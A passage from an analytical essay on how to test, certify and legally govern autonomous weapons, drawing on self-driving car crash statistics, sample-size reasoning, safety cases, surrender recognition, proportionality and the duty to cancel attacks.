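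The average driver may also be too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. People driving newer cars are one tougher baseline. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than all human drivers over 25.3 million miles, and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models. Phil Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, wants a comparison with a "careful and competent" driver. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* applies that standard to a Waymo crash during a chaotic school drop-off in Santa Monica. A machine may brake faster than a person would have, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly.

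Professional drivers are another possible baseline. A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans found that Waymo's rate of fatal and serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that a third of the report's case was one incident in which a person driving a Tesla at 98 miles per hour hit a line of stopped cars and killed someone. One of the stopped cars then bumped a Waymo.

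Removing that crash would lower the ratio from 1.5 to 1.0. But removing it only for Waymo would be unfair, because the human figures also include drivers whom somebody else hit. The main problem is that a few crashes are too few to give a precise ratio. If there were three crashes, the margin of error would run from about a third of the ride-hail drivers' rate to more than four times that rate.

### What a battlefield lacks

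Self-driving cars produce data every day, but most weapons sit in storage until a war. Patriot batteries made 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At that rate, reaching 2,995 engagements would take about 272 such wars. Ukraine's drones fly often enough to produce a large sample, but an army needs evidence before it first uses a weapon without control, and a new war may be unlike the last one.

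A car crash also leaves a record. American rules require companies to report crashes of automated cars, and the police, hospitals and insurers keep their own files. Even so, the IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also notes that companies other than Waymo don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. After a drone attack, the wreckage may lie behind enemy lines, and the two sides may disagree about whether the dead were civilians.

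It also matters who writes the record. Jang used a language model to work out from the companies' written accounts which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the position of the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's output matched this in only seven. Jang thinks this is because the output reflected the way the companies described the events. An army that writes the only account of its own strikes could bias a weapon's record in the same way, even without lying.

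The sample-size formula also assumes independent trials. Ten drones running the same software that attack the same village in the same fog provide much less information than ten attacks in different places. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials at each site and *r* measures how similar results at the same site are. If testers hold 100 trials at each of 30 sites and *r* is 0.1, their 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 275 independent ones. With no mistakes, they could rule out error rates above about 1.1 percent, rather than the 0.1 percent that 3,000 independent trials would allow.

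Finally, other road users usually try to avoid a crash. An enemy tries to make the weapon fail.

### New conditions, enemies and updates

A test result applies only to conditions like those of the test. If a weapon errs 0.1 percent of the time in clear weather and 5 percent in snow, and a tenth of its missions take place in snow, its overall error rate is 0.59 percent, almost six times what a test in clear weather would show. Testers can add snow to the programme if they think of it, but they cannot test for conditions that nobody expects, and software rarely gives a reliable warning when it meets such conditions.

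An intelligent enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions. A certain pattern of paint or heat might make the software mistake a bus for a missile launcher. If that pattern appears by chance in one of every 10,000 scenes, a random test of 3,000 scenes has only a 26 percent chance of including it. An enemy that discovers the pattern could put it on every bus near its positions, either to waste the attacker's weapons or to provoke an atrocity. The error rate from the random test would then not predict the weapon's error rate in combat.

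Testers can respond by hiring a team to attack the weapon as an enemy would. This is a good way to find flaws, but it doesn't produce an error rate, because testers still don't know how often an enemy will exploit the flaws the team finds. The team may also find none because it lacked time or imagination.

Software updates cause a different problem, because evidence gathered before an update is, strictly speaking, about a different product. Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, since dividing them would leave too few for each, and it checks every new version separately before release. The pooled miles are reasonable evidence of how the service has affected road safety, but weaker evidence of how safe the newest version is.

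Drones in Ukraine need constant updates because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage. If an army released one version a month and wanted 2,995 new trials for each, it would have to run about 100 trials a day. It could reduce the work by replaying old sensor recordings through the new software to check whether the update had broken something that used to work. But a slow approval process can also get people killed, as the delay in patching the Patriot's clock did in 1991.

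Discarding everything the engineers know may be too strict. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of system safety, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nobody knew anything about it except how far it had driven. Developers have reasons for confidence before the first mile, so it is more useful to ask how much confidence the driving adds.

Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that their weapon errs once in 10,000 encounters, and think there is a 10 percent chance that a hidden flaw raises the rate to 1 in 100. After 300 trials without a mistake, the probability of the flaw falls to about 0.6 percent. That is far fewer than 30,000 trials, but they are enough only because the engineers ruled out every other error rate in advance. If the weapon might also err once in 1,000 encounters, 300 trials without a mistake would do little to rule that out.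 An independent reviewer would therefore have to examine the reasons for a manufacturer's initial confidence instead of taking it as given.

### Simulation

Simulated trials cost little, so testers can run as many as the table above calls for. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that fills virtual roads with realistic traffic. About 6,000 episodes with the planning software of Autoware, a free self-driving system, produced 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate.

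That is useful evidence against the planning software in this setup, but a good score would have been weaker evidence for it. The simulator gave the software the exact position of every object, so the test did not cover mistakes in recognising objects. Arkin's simulated drone had the same advantage.

Running more simulated trials reduces the statistical error but not the error in the simulator itself. A weapon could complete three million simulated runs without an error, which would seem to rule out an error rate above one in a million, and still err in one of every 1,000 real encounters. This would happen if one real encounter in 500 included something the simulator leaves out, such as a farmer carrying a long tool through smoke, and the weapon erred in half of those encounters. Testers can look for such gaps by running some of the same situations in the field and comparing the results,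 but for war they can do this only with situations they can stage.

Waymo has also reconstructed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, putting its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of the crashes when it replaced the other driver.

Armies could do something similar with the Tornado shootdown or the attack on the convoy in Uruzgan. Such replays would show whether a machine avoids known human mistakes. They could not reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because investigators rarely report on the many cases where soldiers correctly held their fire.

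### Formal limits and safety cases

For some rules, engineers can replace testing with mathematical proof. They can prove that a program never sends the attack command when the weapon's calculated position is outside a permitted zone or when more than 20 minutes have passed since launch. Such a proof covers every possible input, including those no tester would have tried.

Proof that a weapon will obey a limit on where it can do harm still depends on the weapon's calculated position. If jamming can shift that position by 200 metres, the zone needs a margin of at least 200 metres inside the real boundary. Nobody can define a civilian exactly in terms of camera pixels, so nobody can prove in a similar way that a weapon will never attack one. Formal limits are best at controlling where and when a weapon can do harm.

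A safety case combines such proofs with tests and other evidence to support each step of an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo uses one to decide whether to release its software. The company lists the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and checks the evidence against them. Afterwards, it uses crash statistics to check whether the process worked.

This can greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose an army accepts one false engagement per 1,000 launches. It could try to show that the search area contains on average fewer than 0.02 civilian vehicles per mission, and that the weapon attacks fewer than 5 percent of those it meets. Multiplying the two limits gives 0.001, the accepted rate. The first claim would need about 150 independent periods of surveillance with no civilian vehicle in sight, and the second would need 59 trials without a mistake, for a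 total of about 209 observations instead of 2,995.

This saving also gives the argument more ways to fail. If two claims each have 95 percent confidence, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 90 percent. And if villagers flee along a farm track that was always empty before, the first claim fails even though every test result is still correct.

Developers usually write their own safety cases, so they have an interest in overlooking such possibilities. A safety case makes the assumptions visible to an outside reviewer, if there is one and military secrecy does not keep the evidence from them.

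### Staged deployment

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, with rules that officials would revise as evidence came in. Waymo expanded in roughly this way, opening its public service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Its driverless miles in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024.

An army could begin by having people approve each attack while the software recorded what it would have done alone. Someone could then investigate each disagreement as a possible mistake. If the software made no wrong choice in 299 encounters with civilian vehicles, the army could allow unsupervised attacks in areas with few civilians, and widen the limits as the record grew.

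This would provide evidence from real combat, which no test range can. But the first stage requires a working radio link, and the army wants the weapon for places where jamming has cut that link. The enemy would also be studying the weapon during the trial. The people near the first targets would bear the risk without having agreed to it.

Staged deployment also depends on someone being able to stop it. Even Waymo's results differed between cities. Its crash rate in the IIHS study was 76 percent below that of human drivers in Phoenix but 3 percent above it in Austin, where there was little data. Cruise, a competitor, shut down its driverless programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. An army that is losing ground has strong reasons to keep using a weapon after a similar accident, so a commander would have to set the conditions for stopping in advance.

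### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, would make certification the main safeguard. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that "meaningful human control" requires people to make decisions in conditions where they are known to fail. Her example is from 1994, when American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown.

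She proposes that people certify two things instead. At the strategic level, senior decision-makers certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. At the design level, the manufacturer and the military prove that the weapon can find and attack such a target better than people could in similar circumstances, and that it is well protected against hacking. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

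In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against buildings and other fixed targets that are well mapped. Weapons that look for moving targets did not, because their vision software was too fragile. She shows a program that recognised a school bus in its normal position but failed when the bus was in unusual poses, which are common on a battlefield. She thinks armies would have a duty to use such weapons if they ever proved better than people.

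Cummings is right that a person with a stop button and two seconds to use it provides little protection. Her two levels also make it easier to locate a failure. In 1999 an American guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, because the target planners had used faulty maps and supplied the wrong coordinates. The mistake was in the choice of target, so certifying the bomb would not have saved them. A full certification system would therefore also have to measure how often the planners are wrong.

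But certification depends entirely on evidence about error rates, and Cummings acknowledges that engineers do not yet know how to certify such systems for war or civilian use. Recognition software has improved since 2019, but changing conditions and hostile interference are still problems. A certificate could also make commanders less cautious.

Certifying a weapon does not justify removing an operator who can still intervene, unless tests show that the operator's interventions do more harm than good. The same is true of Arkin's ethical governor.

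### Certifying the weapon with its handler

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) suggests that armies treat opaque AI systems somewhat like military dogs. A handler cannot explain exactly how the dog makes decisions, but has trained with it long enough to notice when it is likely to misbehave. The handler decides when to let the dog off the leash and is responsible for what it does.

Soldiers would likewise join a weapon's training, learn what data it uses, and try to trick or break it. They would refuse missions where it was likely to fail, and help investigate its mistakes. Wood thinks an army cannot just buy a finished system and use it responsibly, any more than it could buy a trained dog and expect it to obey a stranger.

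Armies test dogs together with their handlers, and they could certify weapons the same way. A test of the weapon alone would miss the handler's effect, as it would with the careful and careless anti-tank crews. If a handler refused four out of five missions in snow, the overall error rate in the weather example would fall from 0.59 percent to about 0.2 percent with no change to the software.

Wood lists several limits to the analogy with dogs. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons, whereas a dog's mistake doesn't spread to other dogs. Dogs also aren't vulnerable to poisoned training data or electronic attack. Soldiers can become too attached to machines. One soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot, though such robots are meant to keep soldiers out of danger.

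A more basic difference is that a handler can often call a dog back when a child appears, but an operator cannot call back a drone that has lost its link. The operator's skill can therefore improve only the decision to launch. Even then, experience with the drone helps mainly in conditions like earlier ones, and an update can make that experience out of date overnight.

Wood sketches the idea without test results, so it is unclear how well handlers could predict a weapon's failures. To find out, testers could ask handlers to read descriptions of missions and mark those they would refuse, then run all of them. If the weapon erred as often on the missions the handlers accepted as on those they refused, their familiarity with it would be of little use. Certifying each handler-weapon pair would also take many trials. Showing an error rate below 1 percent requires 299 trials without an error,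 so 100 pairs would need almost 30,000. Pooling the results would require fewer trials, but it could hide a few handlers who launch when they should not.

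## Surrender to a machine

Testers can count a weapon's mistakes only if they know which attacks were wrong. That can be hard to establish when the soldiers attacked were trying to surrender, and in Ukraine some soldiers now surrender to machines.

On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had, for the first time, captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, without infantry. He said the Russians there had surrendered. The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) reports that he did not say how many had surrendered, and that experts saw the statement mainly as a PR move.

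He did not say which operation he meant either. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests he meant an assault by the Khartiia brigade north of Kharkiv, but the published account of that assault does not mention a surrender. Ukrainian soldiers who later entered the position found corpses.

It is therefore unclear who noticed the surrender that Zelenskyy described, though it was probably a person watching a screen. In a comparable operation near Lyptsi in December 2024, soldiers still drove the ground robots by remote control, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026).

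Surrenders to flying drones are better documented. Under a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live", a Russian soldier can arrange a time by text message, wait for a drone, and follow it out of the combat zone with his hands up. In July 2026, messages from a drone's loudspeaker persuaded three Russians near Pokrovsk to surrender, and they followed the drone to Ukrainian positions, Жоров (2026) reports for the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал.

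The largest recent case involved robots less directly. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes a Ukrainian offensive in which operators in distant command centres controlled gun-carrying robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. Ukraine says it captured over 250 soldiers, and its video, which CNN could not verify, shows human captors guarding them. Some prisoners said they had been eating bark and grass, so hunger may have mattered as much as the robots.

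None of these reports describes software recognising a surrender on its own. Where the details are known, a person communicated through the machine and soldiers took the prisoners into custody.

If the link had failed, the outcome would have depended on the type of machine. A loudspeaker drone might have flown home and left the three Russians to find their own way. A remotely fired gun would probably have stopped firing, because nobody could pull the trigger. An attack drone that had locked on to a soldier would have kept flying at him after he raised his hands. A drone that searched for people might have been even more dangerous, because a soldier who leaves his trench to surrender is easier to detect than one who stays under cover.

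### What the rule protects

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, which means anyone who is already held by the enemy, "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. The protection ends if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The rule covers anyone whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat, so an attacker who fails to look can still violate it.

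States have not agreed on a single sign of surrender. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), notes that France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier bending to put down a rifle may look much like one about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers are even harder to recognize, because the law protects them without requiring any signal, and an unconscious man may lie as still as a sniper.

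Some people also pretend to surrender in order to attack, which is perfidy, a violation of the laws of war. An enemy could easily exploit a machine that treated every raised hand as a surrender, but if the machine ignored raised hands after a single trick, it would kill people who were sincerely surrendering.

### Sparrow's argument

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) grants that machines may become good at telling military targets from civilian ones, but argues that they could still fail to recognise surrender. A machine would have to perceive what people are doing as well as what they are, and then interpret their actions. People who surrender intend to stop fighting and to make that known, and the signals vary between countries and types of unit. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2015, so Sparrow's point about perception is now weaker than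 his point about interpretation.

He describes three standards of reliability. The lowest is the actual record of soldiers, which is Arkin's benchmark. The next is the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check. The highest is near perfection, on the grounds that a surrendered soldier has a right not to be attacked and that a machine's abilities have no obvious upper limit.

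Suppose that soldiers in practice shoot 10 of every 100 enemies who try to surrender, and that conscientious soldiers shoot three. A machine that shot five would meet a standard based on what soldiers actually do, but fail one based on what conscientious soldiers do. Sparrow doesn't choose between these standards, but there is a good argument for the second, which is that a soldier who surrenders to a robot is owed no less than one who surrenders to a person.

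Sparrow also distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A torpedo fired at a ship is on a tight leash, though it may take up to 40 minutes to arrive. If the ship surrenders in the meantime, he considers its sinking a tragedy but not a crime, because the person who fired had checked the target. A weapon on a long leash searches for hours or months and may attack targets that nobody has checked. Sparrow thinks such weapons might be acceptable if the risk were low enough, but he is uneasy about launching something that could strike months later whether or not its target had surrendered.

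If each soldier in an area has a 0.1 percent chance of surrendering in any given minute, a particular soldier has about a 16 percent chance of surrendering within three hours. The danger grows more slowly if captors take prisoners away, but a drone operating alone cannot do that.

Because a machine cannot take prisoners, soldiers who surrender to one when no enemy troops are nearby may, in Sparrow's view, lawfully rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. The other side might then come to see every surrender to a machine as a trick.

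### Replies from the law and from patience

Nathan Wood thinks critics demand more than the law requires. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) points out that the person surrendering has to express the intention clearly, so the attacker does not have to guess it. Laying down a weapon and raising both hands is a visible pattern that software can learn. He cites claims that some South Korean sentry guns already recognise several signs of surrender, though he gives no error rate.

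This answer works well for a soldier standing in the open with empty hands, but less well for a wounded man who cannot signal. In that case, Wood argues, the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look before firing, but a pilot or an artillery crew often cannot, so the law does not expect them to know as much.

A different reply builds on Arkin's point that a robot can risk waiting. John Canning, an early American writer on armed robots, suggested that such robots might attack only forces that are firing at the time, or only the enemy's weapons. Wood makes a similar point about civil wars, where fighters may wear no uniform and attackers often have to hold their fire until someone acts violently.

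Testers can also check whether a machine follows the rule of firing only on people who fire, because whether someone fired a rifle is a fact. A machine that followed the rule would spare most wounded and surrendering soldiers without having to interpret a gesture, though it would still have to identify who fired in a crowded trench.

Sparrow objects that enemy soldiers would stop shooting whenever the robot came near. He concedes that a weapon whose presence stopped enemy fire would still be useful, but it could not attack troops on the move. The rule suits a robot guarding a gate much better than a small attack drone whose battery is running down.

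### Whether the artillery comparison holds

Artillery cannot accept a surrender either, and armies use it lawfully every day. The comparison works for a weapon with a specific target and little time between launch and strike. A commander who sends a drone to destroy a bunker that someone has just observed takes much the same risk as one who orders a shell, if the drone arrives a minute later.

It works less well for a weapon that picks out individuals. A gun crew several kilometres away has no picture of the man in the trench, but a drone that searches for soldiers uses one to select him. The same image may also show his empty hands. The force chose a weapon that neither shows the commander this image nor responds to signs of surrender in it.

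If a commander's legal duties depended only on what the commander knew after launch, armies could reduce those duties by buying weapons that sent back less information. The ICRC rejects such a rule, arguing that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a force from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. That seems right when a piloted drone or an infantry unit could carry out the attack. The comparison with artillery is stronger when shelling is the only realistic alternative, since shells would also kill surrendering men.

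Scale also matters because the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. One drone that fails to recognise a raised hand does not amount to fighting on that basis, but a swarm that repeatedly searches a trench and attacks anyone in uniform might, even if nobody intended it, because no gesture would save the people inside. Wood accepts that autonomous weapons need at least some means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless they are used in a way that avoids the problem, as a single strike may.

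His main example does not fit this well. In it, a small armed drone enters an enemy headquarters and kills every soldier inside, identifying them by their uniforms. A soldier who drops his rifle is still in uniform, so the drone would need another way to recognise that he had surrendered.

Mines add little to the argument, since most states have banned the anti-personnel kind. The CAPTOR torpedo mine is a better precedent, but the problem of surrender mostly doesn't arise with it, because it attacked submerged submarines and a submarine normally surrenders by surfacing.

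### Testing without an answer key

To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon attacks fewer than 1 percent of surrendering soldiers, testers need 299 independent surrenders in which it makes no mistake. There is plenty of footage of Russian soldiers surrendering to flying drones, according to 404 Media, but soldiers who surrender together provide less evidence than the same number surrendering separately. If an army had video of 250 men surrendering at the same place, they would count as about ten independent cases, using the earlier correction for similar trials and a similarity of 0.1. Even if the weapon made no mistake with any of the 250, testers could not rule out an error rate of one in four at the same level of confidence.

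Actors could stage thousands more surrenders, and this would be worth doing for the standard gestures. But actors know what the test is for, and they are not starving, concussed or afraid of their own officers. Staged false surrenders are even less realistic, because a real enemy can watch how the machine responds and change tactics.

Suppose a drone meets 1,000 soldiers, ten of whom are surrendering. It recognises nine of the ten and mistakes 5 percent of the others for people surrendering, so it spares about 50 soldiers who are still fighting. An army might accept sparing them. But once the enemy learns that the drone spares soldiers who raise their hands, far more than 50 may do so, and the army will be tempted to set the software to require stronger evidence of surrender. The error rate measured in testing would then no longer apply.

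The right answers are also uncertain. A tester can check whether an object is a tank by inspecting it, but whether a crawling man with a rifle beside him "should be recognized" as out of the fight is a legal judgement that depends partly on who is looking. Umbrello and Wood (2021) argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* that the answer varies with the capabilities of both sides, so each type of weapon will probably need its own standard. Testers then could not simply reuse one weapon's labelled videos for another.

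Suppose a panel of lawyers labels 1,000 clips and gets 50 of them wrong. A flawless machine would then appear to be wrong 5 percent of the time. Adding more clips with equally unreliable labels would never show that its true error rate was below 1 percent. Removing the disputed clips would make the score look better by leaving out the hardest cases. A more cautious method is to count an attack as a mistake if any member of the panel thought the person was protected. That would require the weapon to hold its fire in doubtful cases, at some military disadvantage.

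Knowing what happened next can also bias panels. If they learn that the crawling man had a grenade, they may judge an attack on him more leniently, although legally they should consider only what the attacker could have known at the time. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, tested laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience for this bias. Testers can guard against it by stopping each clip before the outcome.

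### Proportionality has no agreed scale

Lawyers agree on the easy cases of surrender. An unarmed man with his hands up is protected, and a man who is shooting is not. Proportionality is harder to judge because there is no accepted scale for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage.

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, studied how consistently people apply the rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, their participants included 289 academic experts from 11 countries and 234 military officers. Unlike laypeople, the experts and officers responded well to relevant factors. But the experts did not reach reasonable agreement on how many civilians an attack may kill as a side effect. In a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, the researchers conclude that this disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical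 guidance at all.

A machine therefore has no agreed correct answer to match. If one expert would accept up to 2 civilian deaths for a given target and another would accept up to 20, a weapon with a limit of 10 is too permissive for the first and too strict for the second. More trials would show how reliably the weapon applied its limit, but not whether the limit was right.

People face the same disagreement, so it does not show that they judge better than machines would. But a commander decides about a particular attack and can explain the decision afterwards, whereas software programmed with a number could apply one contested answer to thousands of attacks.

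Comparing two ways of attacking the same target is easier than deciding how many deaths are acceptable. In Wood's headquarters example, a bomb would kill all five to ten civilians in the building, while the drone would mistakenly shoot three to five. He argues that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and the attacker may even have to choose it. Testers could measure the difference in civilian casualties, but the comparison can't establish that the bomb would be lawful, and it leaves out the soldiers who try to surrender.

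### Limiting the targets or the place

The ICRC proposes to avoid most of these judgements by banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present.

The two limits solve different problems. Using the weapon only where there are no civilians removes most of the difficulty with proportionality, but it doesn't protect soldiers who try to surrender. A trench that contains only enemy soldiers is a place where one of them is likely to put his hands up, so the absence of civilians nearby is only a partial defence of anti-personnel drones.

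Limiting targets to military objects helps more with surrender but doesn't remove the problem, because tanks have crews. According to Sparrow, a crew that wants to surrender typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out. Developers could train software to recognize these signs much more easily than the many things a frightened infantryman might do, and testers could stage them with real tanks. Vehicles could also carry a radio beacon that signals surrender. Sparrow thinks this is plausible for tanks, ships and aircraft but not for every soldier or militia member. A beacon could also break, or the same jamming that cut the weapon's link could block its signal.

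With missiles and unmanned drones as targets, nobody aboard can surrender, so the problem disappears.

This restriction would prevent an army from sending drones without a link to hunt infantry or the ordinary trucks that supply them. That could be a serious loss for Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia. Ukraine could still use piloted drones, fibre-optic drones and artillery against those targets, and it could let software finish an attack on a position that a pilot had just checked.

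## The legal duty to cancel an attack and the United Nations talks

The American helicopter pilots who attacked a convoy in Uruzgan in 2010 stopped firing when they saw the kind of clothing Afghan women wear. The law requires attackers to stop in such a case. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

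Nobody can cancel a Harpy's attack after launch, whatever they learn. If that made launching one illegal, firing artillery would be illegal for the same reason.

### Duties before and after launch

Article 57 begins with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Its other duties apply at different times:

- Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful.
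- They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.
- They must not launch the attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive.
- The attacking force must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it.
- If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the force must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.
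- Once the attack is under way, the people in charge and the soldiers carrying it out must cancel or suspend it if it turns out to be unlawful.

Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The protocol uses the word in the duties to check the target and choose the weapon, but not in the duty to cancel an attack. In the Red Cross's study of customary law, the duty is to do everything feasible to cancel. Customary law binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty, which matters because the United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to the protocol. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, accept that most of the protocol's rules on attacks reflect customary law.

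States did not give up artillery or unguided bombs when they ratified the protocol, although neither shells nor unguided bombs can be stopped once fired or dropped. This counts against a stricter reading that someone could argue for, in which a force breaks the rule by making cancellation impossible because the treaty's wording has no exception.

On a lenient reading, the duty begins only when a problem "becomes apparent" to someone who can act on it. This reading fits artillery but, as with surrender, it would reward armies for knowing less, because a crew that launched a Harpy and learned nothing more would never break the rule.

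The duty to cancel is better read together with the duty to choose suitable weapons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a radar and has both a Harpy and a Harop, whose operator can watch the target and abort. If the Harop would work equally well, launching the Harpy would breach the duty to take feasible precautions. If jamming would cut the Harop's link, its abort function offers little protection and the Harpy may be lawful. A commander who launches the Harpy must then know enough beforehand to make up for being unable to correct a mistake later.

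It is also unclear when a drone's long search becomes an attack, which the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. If the attack begins at launch, a commander has decided on it and can be expected to have checked the area. If each dive on a target is a separate attack, no person has decided on that attack or checked its target. The first interpretation keeps a person in charge of the legal duties, but the commander must then be able to justify an attack on anything the drone may select.

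### A minute in flight or three hours of searching

A rough calculation shows how much more the ability to cancel matters for a searching drone than for a shell. Suppose that someone is watching the target area and needs 40 seconds to notice a problem, decide, and send a command. Suppose also that an event that would make the attack unlawful, such as a bus stopping beside the target, happens on average once every 100 hours. Cancelling can help only if the event happens at least 40 seconds before impact:

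chance that cancelling would help = 1 − e^(−(time in the air − 40 seconds) ÷ 100 hours)

| Weapon | Time in the air | Launches in which cancelling would help |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | 1 minute | 1 in 18,000 |
| Drone with a short search | 20 minutes | 1 in 310 |
| Drone with a long search | 3 hours | 1 in 34 |

The ability to cancel would be useful more than 500 times as often with the three-hour drone as with the shell. An artillery crew loses almost nothing by firing a shell it can't recall, because most problems would arise too late for anyone to act on them. Limiting the drone's search to 20 minutes removes about nine-tenths of the cases in which a commander would want to recall it.

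These numbers apply only if someone keeps watching. If nobody saw the bus, even a perfect radio link would not save its passengers. But a force that stopped watching to avoid learning about such problems would hardly be taking constant care.

Artillery crews can also stop between shots. If a crew plans to fire ten shells and a spotter reports a bus after the first, the crew can hold back the other nine. A commander who launches ten drones at once gives up the chance to stop partway, but could keep some of it by launching them at intervals.

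### How much intervention the law requires

Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught at the US Naval War College, argue that an outright ban on autonomous weapons would be "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". They think some conceivable weapons would be illegal in themselves, but others would be illegal only if someone used them in breach of the ordinary rules on attacks. Like Deveraux, they stress the decisions people make before launch. They also warn that an early ban could rule out weapons that would have harmed fewer civilians.

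They are right that the law does not forbid the whole category. But they say the only substantive difference between a fully autonomous weapon and a supervised one, such as Patriot, is that a person monitors the supervised weapon and can override it. For the duty to cancel, that difference matters most. They also thought a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. That claim was doubtful even in 2013, since Israel had exported the Harpy in the 1990s.

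McFarland's *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* starts from people's duties rather than types of weapon. The law of war does not specify how much a person must be able to intervene, but people must keep the practical ability to carry out the duties it gives them. They need enough information about the attack and enough power to change what the weapon does as circumstances change.

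McFarland acknowledges that states often tolerate less than this. Crews cannot guide every missile in flight, and armies leave mines unattended for long periods. He therefore treats the required amount of intervention as a matter of managing risk. When a weapon is autonomous, the soldier's task changes from operating it lawfully to watching for developments that make a violation too likely and responding to them. Risks particular to these weapons include software that fails in situations its developers did not prepare it for, and a "runaway failure" that nobody can stop.

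This approach explains why a shell and a drone that flies for three hours deserve different treatment even though neither can receive a command. But it does not establish how much risk is acceptable. It is also hard to apply to a weapon without a link, because the person responsible can neither watch nor respond. The risk over the whole time the weapon will be active must therefore be acceptable before launch.

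### Who answers for the weapon

Some critics think it is unfair to hold a commander responsible for what a weapon does if the commander cannot switch it off. This is a version of the responsibility gap, the idea that a machine could do something that would be a war crime if a person did it, and no one would be to blame.

Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument for the responsibility gap in 2007. The programmer may have warned the army that the machine could make mistakes, and cannot predict everything it will do. The commander did not choose the target. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that it would be unethical to use such weapons, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war. A delegate in a United Nations transcript raised the same worry, arguing that human control was necessary to determine who would be legally responsible for a war crime.

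The usual reply is that whoever launches the weapon remains responsible for launching it. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search an area for three hours. Refugees enter the area after half an hour, and the drone kills several of them half an hour later. The commander cannot be blamed for failing to stop a drone that could not be stopped, but investigators can still ask why the commander allowed a three-hour search near a road that refugees might use.

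Other people may also be at fault. A planner may have entered the wrong coordinates, or a manufacturer may have hidden bad test results. But perhaps nobody is to blame for a flaw that careful engineers missed and a careful commander had no reason to suspect, as when a fin fails on a well-made bomb and the bomb falls on a house. Autonomous weapons could make such cases more common than they already are, because their software can fail in more ways and a long search gives unforeseen events more time to happen.

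Criminal law leaves a wider gap. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker does it intentionally, and launching a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows the harm will be clearly excessive. A commander who launches a drone or orders an airstrike after careless checks may therefore breach Article 57 without committing a war crime.

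The state remains responsible in all these cases. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a war is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. An army could go further and compensate victims of a weapon its operators cannot stop, even if no one was at fault. That would give it a financial reason to use the weapon sparingly, but it would not satisfy people who think someone should be punished.

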